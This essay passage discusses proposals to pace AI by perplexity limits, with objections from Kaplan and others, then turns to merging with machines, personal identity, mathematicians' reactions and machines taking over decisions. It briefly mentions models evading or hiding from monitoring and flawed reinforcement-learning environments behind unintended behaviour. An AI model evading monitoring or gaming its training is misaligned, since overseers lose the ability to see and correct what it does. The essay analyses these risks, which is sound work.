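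Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. IA therefore has a place in the plan, since more capable people could safely have more capable machines. But it is unclear which abilities count. If they include what people can do with AI, the limit will restrict very little, because every better model makes its users more capable and so raises the limit for the next model. If only unaided abilities count, the limit will hardly move for decades.

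Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a shared measure. It shows how well a language model predicts text it did not see in training, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word, or piece of a word, is on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely ones.

Eight days earlier, Pachocki had explained in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) why this number might matter so much. He thinks the many abilities of AI systems mostly come from one process, learning to predict a huge body of text, so progress in prediction should be a good guide to general progress. He also published OpenAI's own scores, although they help show competitors where the company stands. OpenAI measured them on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a logarithmic scale, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity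 messen* (2026). With natural logarithms, the usual choice, this is a perplexity of about 2.7.

Perplexity is an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people, because people are bad at predicting the next piece of a text. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were worse at this than even fairly small language models. By this measure, machines had overtaken people before ChatGPT came out, when machines were still much worse than people at most other things. Companies would have to find out what models with a given perplexity score can do and set the limits accordingly.

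Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published his own company's curve in return. But he had three objections to using the measure as a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity), but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

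Kaplan also thinks a company could cheat at almost no cost, by changing its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. For a text of *N* pieces, where the model gave the piece that actually came next at each point a probability *p*ᵢ,

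perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

A model that never uses the letter Z gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test makes the model's perplexity infinite. This is the worst possible score, even though the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch this trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

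The remaining objection is that a limit meant to make AI safer would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep inventing better training methods without using them. If the limit ended or somebody broke it, these unused methods could produce a sudden jump in capability, and anyone who stole them could use them sooner. They also find it plausible that later stages of training alone could turn an existing model into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the limit would come too late to prevent one.

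They still support it, because they think a delay is valuable and companies could improve a flawed standard once it existed. This seems right as long as nobody treats the limit as sufficient. But the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obey it, or a penalty for those that don't. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Pachocki has argued that AI companies can't handle the risks alone and need to cooperate more with governments, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*. Governments could at least penalize companies that exceed the limit.

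### Evidence that could change minds

Few of these writers have said what would prove them wrong, but their arguments imply predictions. If Soundar and alkjash are right, a strong model should achieve much more with an expert than by itself. Researchers could test this by comparing how the same model, with the same computing power, performs with experts, with beginners, and alone. If it did nearly as well alone, the danger would come mainly from the machine. Researchers could also keep one model unchanged for a year and see whether its users kept achieving more with it, as Soundar and alkjash expect during a pause.

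Supporters of cyborgism need evidence that safety research is gaining more from AI than other AI research is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Similar figures for safety research alone, with some measure of what that research achieved, would help show whether it is gaining more.

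Yudkowsky's plan is harder to test because nobody has enhanced people the way he wants. But his reason for it would be weaker if ordinary researchers could predict, before training a model, how it would behave in situations nobody had tried, and if their predictions stayed accurate as models became more capable. The case for smarter researchers, and for a halt, would be stronger if the predictions got worse with each new model.

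Altman and Brockman would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. Kaplan would track perplexity, a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies should therefore treat a model that can reliably hide what it is doing as a reason to stop. A sceptic like Downes would probably also want to see a company stop at a limit it had announced while a competitor kept going.

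## Would merged people still be themselves, and does human centrality matter?

Merging with a machine could end the person who merges, even if it were safe for everyone else. Vinge raised this worry near the end of his 1993 essay, after imagining the best possible outcome. In that future, humans become their own successors, people who stay unaltered are treated kindly, and anyone can live as long as the universe lasts. Vinge still found the philosophical problems intimidating, because it was hard to say in what sense the people who began such lives would still be there later.

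### Vinge's doubts about the self

Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because within a few thousand years it would have so little new to think that it would resemble "a repeating tape loop". A very long-lived mind therefore has to grow. But once it has grown enough, it may feel little kinship with its original self, even if it has lost nothing.

Suppose that a mind keeps everything it has and grows by 1% a year. After 70 years, the original makes up about half of it. After a thousand years, the original's share is

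1 / 1.01^1,000 ≈ 0.005%

That is about five words in a novel of 100,000, although no single year brought much change.

The tape loop seems less troubling. Vinge gave no calculation for it, and people forget things. Someone who rereads a favourite novel every three hundred years, and enjoys it each time as if it were new, is not clearly less of a person.

Vinge also expected superhuman minds to communicate much faster than speech allows, and asked what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged". A self could then grow to handle a hard problem and shrink afterwards. If a thousand people had copies of one woman's memory of her wedding, remembering the day would no longer show who had been the bride.

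Vinge thought the trouble was a conflict with "our most deeply held notions of being", as well as humankind leaving "center stage". Most people already know someone cleverer than they are. But when they make promises, own things or fear death, they assume that each mind is separate and remains the same mind over time. If two people pooled half their memories and habits, a court would struggle to decide who owed the debts one of them had run up before the merger.

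He suggested that a future ethics might use bandwidth to distinguish self from others. This is quite plausible, since about 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a brain, which normally act as one person, while two people in conversation exchange perhaps 13 bits per second and remain separate. By this standard, the implants of 2026 have far too little bandwidth to join two minds.

### Replacing a brain in sixty steps

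In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge. Over five years, it enhances all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud. Suppose the clinic does this in sixty monthly steps, each replacing about 1.7% of the brain with electronics that do the same job. Many stroke patients lose more than that in a day, and their families don't doubt that they are the same people. So the customer presumably survives the first month. The same reasoning applies to every later month, yet after sixty months no living brain is left.

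The customer might not even be conscious by then. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, considers a similar case in which each new part responds to signals exactly as the old one did, so that the person goes on behaving normally and saying that they are conscious. Their consciousness could do one of three things:

- It could vanish suddenly. One tiny part, perhaps a single neuron, would then make the difference between a full inner life and none.
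- It could fade. At some stage the person might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked the same as ever.
- It could stay.

Chalmers finds the first two very hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would most likely stay. The argument is strong, but it isn't a proof, because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some people who go blind after brain damage sincerely insist that they can see.

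Schneider proposes testing whether a chip can preserve consciousness on patients who need one in a part of the brain responsible for it. If they reported that some of their experience had gone, that kind of chip would be unsuitable. The test would detect a chip that worked badly, but it couldn't settle the case Chalmers describes, in which the chip copies the old tissue perfectly, because the patient would give the same reports whether or not they still felt anything.

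Even if the customer stays conscious, philosophers disagree about who the customer is. This table compares Merge with a scan that destroys the brain and starts a single copy on a computer:

| View | After sixty monthly replacements | After the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | The same person, if memories and character carry over | Usually the same person |
| Bodily continuity | No longer the same person | No longer the same person |
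| Derek Parfit's view | The same person in a shallow sense, which matters little | The same person in a shallow sense, which matters little |

People who accept psychological continuity think that a person survives through a chain of memories, beliefs and character traits, whatever physical system carries them. Those who require bodily continuity think that a person needs a living brain or body, so someone whose brain and body are gradually replaced by machinery dies at some point in the process. They can hold this view without saying exactly when the death occurs, just as we can call a man bald without knowing how many hairs he had to lose to become bald.

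Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, explains Parfit's view with a patient who has had half their brain replaced by silicon, like the customer after month 30. Most people feel that the patient must either wake up or not. Parfit thought there might be no answer, just as there may be none to whether England after the Norman Conquest of 1066 was the same nation as before. Once we know how much of the patient's mind has continued, we only have to choose how to use the word "same".

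Parfit also argued that identity isn't what matters. In Weir's version, you upload your mind to a computer and survive as the upload. Now suppose you also upload it to a second computer. The two uploads are different people with equal claims to be you, so it seems neither is you. But the first upload is exactly as it would have been without the second. If having one upload is as good as ordinary survival, adding another can't make it as bad as death.

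Parfit concluded that people should care about whether their memories and plans continue, not about whether the future person is strictly them. He also thought they should care about this less than they usually care about survival, and less still as their connections to the future person weaken. If he was right, someone about to start a thousand years of growth has little reason to care about the mind at the end, even if it counts as the same person.

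### Schneider's argument and the best reply

Susan Schneider's target in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) is the belief that a person is a pattern, which many advocates of merging share. Kurzweil, for example, compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. Schneider tests this with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. He lies down in the scanner expecting to wake up cured. Then the doctor tells him that he can come out, and he realises that the cured Jake is somebody else. Schneider's argument runs as follows:

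1. Jake and the android have the same pattern.
2. They are two people, as identical twins are.
3. So having the same pattern isn't enough to make someone the same person.
4. One could add that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. The man who gets out of the scanner does, and the android doesn't.
5. But with this addition, nobody survives by having a machine scan and copy them.

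Schneider concludes that uploading can kill the people who pay for it, and that others might unknowingly end their lives by getting too many enhancements.

The best reply is to accept all five steps and replace the brain gradually. A customer who keeps the new electronics inside their skull follows a continuous path, and there is no second Jake to compete with them. This answers the argument from copying, though it doesn't help people who think survival requires a living brain. It is less clear that this reply works for Merge, which moves the customer's mind to distant computers.

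*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) disputes that gradual replacement is safer than scanning and copying. It considers an intermediate case in which all the neurons change at the same time. If five years is slow enough to survive, it's hard to see why five minutes would be fatal. But speed does seem to matter for ordinary objects. If the owners of a wooden ship replace one plank a month, they still have the same ship at the end, but if they burn it and build another from the same plans, they have a new one. The same may or may not be true of people.

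A larger difficulty is that the reply works best when the new parts do what the old ones did, whereas people would merge to change. Turner and Schneider point out that radical changes to memory or personality could break psychological continuity too. Slow enhancement would therefore be safer for the person. But Buterin wants people to merge to keep up with machines that think a thousand times faster, which leaves little time for slow change.

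Weir sees a further problem for people who want to upload themselves in order to live forever. They think this is possible because they take a person to be just a set of continuities, as Parfit did. But Parfit concluded from this view that one's own survival doesn't matter much, and if he was right, they have lost their main reason for uploading. The problem is less serious for Buterin. His plan could succeed if the merged people carried on human aims, even if they weren't strictly the people who had signed up, though it might be hard to find volunteers on those terms.

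Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements tell customers about the dispute over identity, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks. This seems a reasonable precaution, though it would matter little for today's implants. These leave nearly all of the brain in place, so their users survive on all three views in the table.

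### Giving up centre stage

Even if all humans survived as individuals, they could stop being the most capable thinkers, the ones who make the decisions, or the ones whose good counts most. The roboticist Hans Moravec was willing to let machines surpass people in ability and take over the decisions. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, and he thought people should give them every advantage and bow out when they had nothing left to contribute.

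Comparing the machines to children helps explain why someone might not mind humans losing first place, since most parents are glad when their children outdo them. But parents are glad for the child's sake, because the child has a life to enjoy. If the machines had no experiences, there would be nobody to be glad for. Machines might also take control from people who are still alive, which children don't normally do to their parents.

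Vinge hoped that people would take part in what came next. He saw the merging of minds as part of a long history of change and cooperation, perhaps older than life, and thought that much of what people value, such as knowledge and memory, need never disappear. But he admitted that this also looked a lot like his worst case, in which minds about as capable as ours serve as components of larger ones with a dedication "that would put them in a mental hospital in our era". Being part of a larger mind is worth much less to people who can neither influence it nor leave.

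In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling machines "superhuman". Vallor asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Vallor argues that people who talk this way lose sight of what they care about in human beings and come to value human freedom and judgement less.

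Vallor's essay claims that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system, which is much harder to defend at the end of 2026 than when it was written. There is also no agreed test that could confirm its statement that AI is "dark inside". But the essay's main point doesn't depend on either claim. People don't choose friends by how fast they solve problems, and even if a machine beat people at every task on a list, the list could leave out most of what people value in each other.

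Torres asks who would be allowed to merge and who would own the computers that run uploaded minds. Torres expects billionaires to reserve merging for themselves. They might, though many inventions that began as luxuries, such as mobile phones, spread to most of the world. Ownership is the harder question because it would remain even if everyone could merge. An uploaded person would depend on the computer's owner as a tenant depends on a landlord, but would die if evicted. So people who merged to stay in charge of machines could end up controlled by a company.

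Torres also fears what merging would do to people who got the chance. They would have no bodies, and they could share memories and personality traits so easily that they would melt into a "hive mind" and become a different species. Vinge imagined much the same future but also saw in it "a time unending, where we can truly know one another". Neither outcome follows from the technology alone, since people who could share everything might still choose to share very little.

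### What the mathematicians want to keep

Mathematicians have already had to decide how much it matters to be the most capable. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration. Tao (2026) posted it with the full list of names in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding.

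In the past, solving a famous problem and understanding the mathematics behind it went together. Nobody could solve such a problem without new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. A machine can now produce the solution without any of this happening. The medallists fear that a large number of true-or-false answers will take away the problems that people learn from, but they think AI could also speed up real understanding.

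Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives a good example of learning from a problem without solving it. When he was about 11, Timothy Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the differences between successive cubes:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- differences of those: 12, 18, 24
- differences of those: 6, 6

The last line is constant, and 6 is 3 × 2 × 1. He found that fourth powers end in the same way at 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and so on. This didn't prove the theorem, but when he later studied the subject, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise.

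Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, didn't sign. He says some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others want to understand in order to solve problems. He belongs to the second group and didn't want to tell them that their attitude was wrong. They may also have more to lose when a machine proves a theorem, because they miss the chance to prove it themselves, whereas people who want to understand it can study the machine's proof.

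Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is less worried. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. He compares solving hard problems to finding longitude at sea, once a prized skill that satellites have made unnecessary. But for sailors, knowing the longitude was a means of reaching port. If the medallists are right that understanding is itself the goal of mathematics, a machine can't do the understanding for people.

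The public may not want to pay for mathematicians' understanding if the answers are available without it. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, replies that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't tell what they need to ask. If nobody understands a subject, people can still give the machines orders, but they will often order the wrong thing. Cohn's reply would be weaker if machines became good at finding out what people need. The medallists' own reason would still apply, but mathematics would have to compete for money with everything else people find worthwhile.

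### How superiors treat inferiors

If humans are no longer the most capable beings and no longer make the decisions, their well-being will depend on whether those who do make them care about it. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" is to treat inferiors as one would want superiors to treat oneself, and it would protect people if those in charge followed it. Vinge thought it was a wonderful idea but reported that most of his friends didn't believe it. He remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had published it.

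They had good reason. The ordinary golden rule works fairly well between equals, partly because people who behave badly can expect the same in return. A chicken can't repay a farmer for kindness or cruelty, and people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Vinge conceded that it was hard to say what a superior would gain by following the rule. Even a superintelligence might someday meet something greater than itself, but this would give it a reason to be kind only if the greater being found out how it had behaved and cared.

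Vinge concluded, more modestly, that if people managed to follow the rule themselves, that might be some indication of how plausible such kindness is. Their example would be encouraging, but kindness to chickens wouldn't oblige a machine to be kind to people. People may still have some influence, because developers train AI systems on human writing, including writing about how to treat the weak, though nobody knows how much of that a superintelligence would keep.
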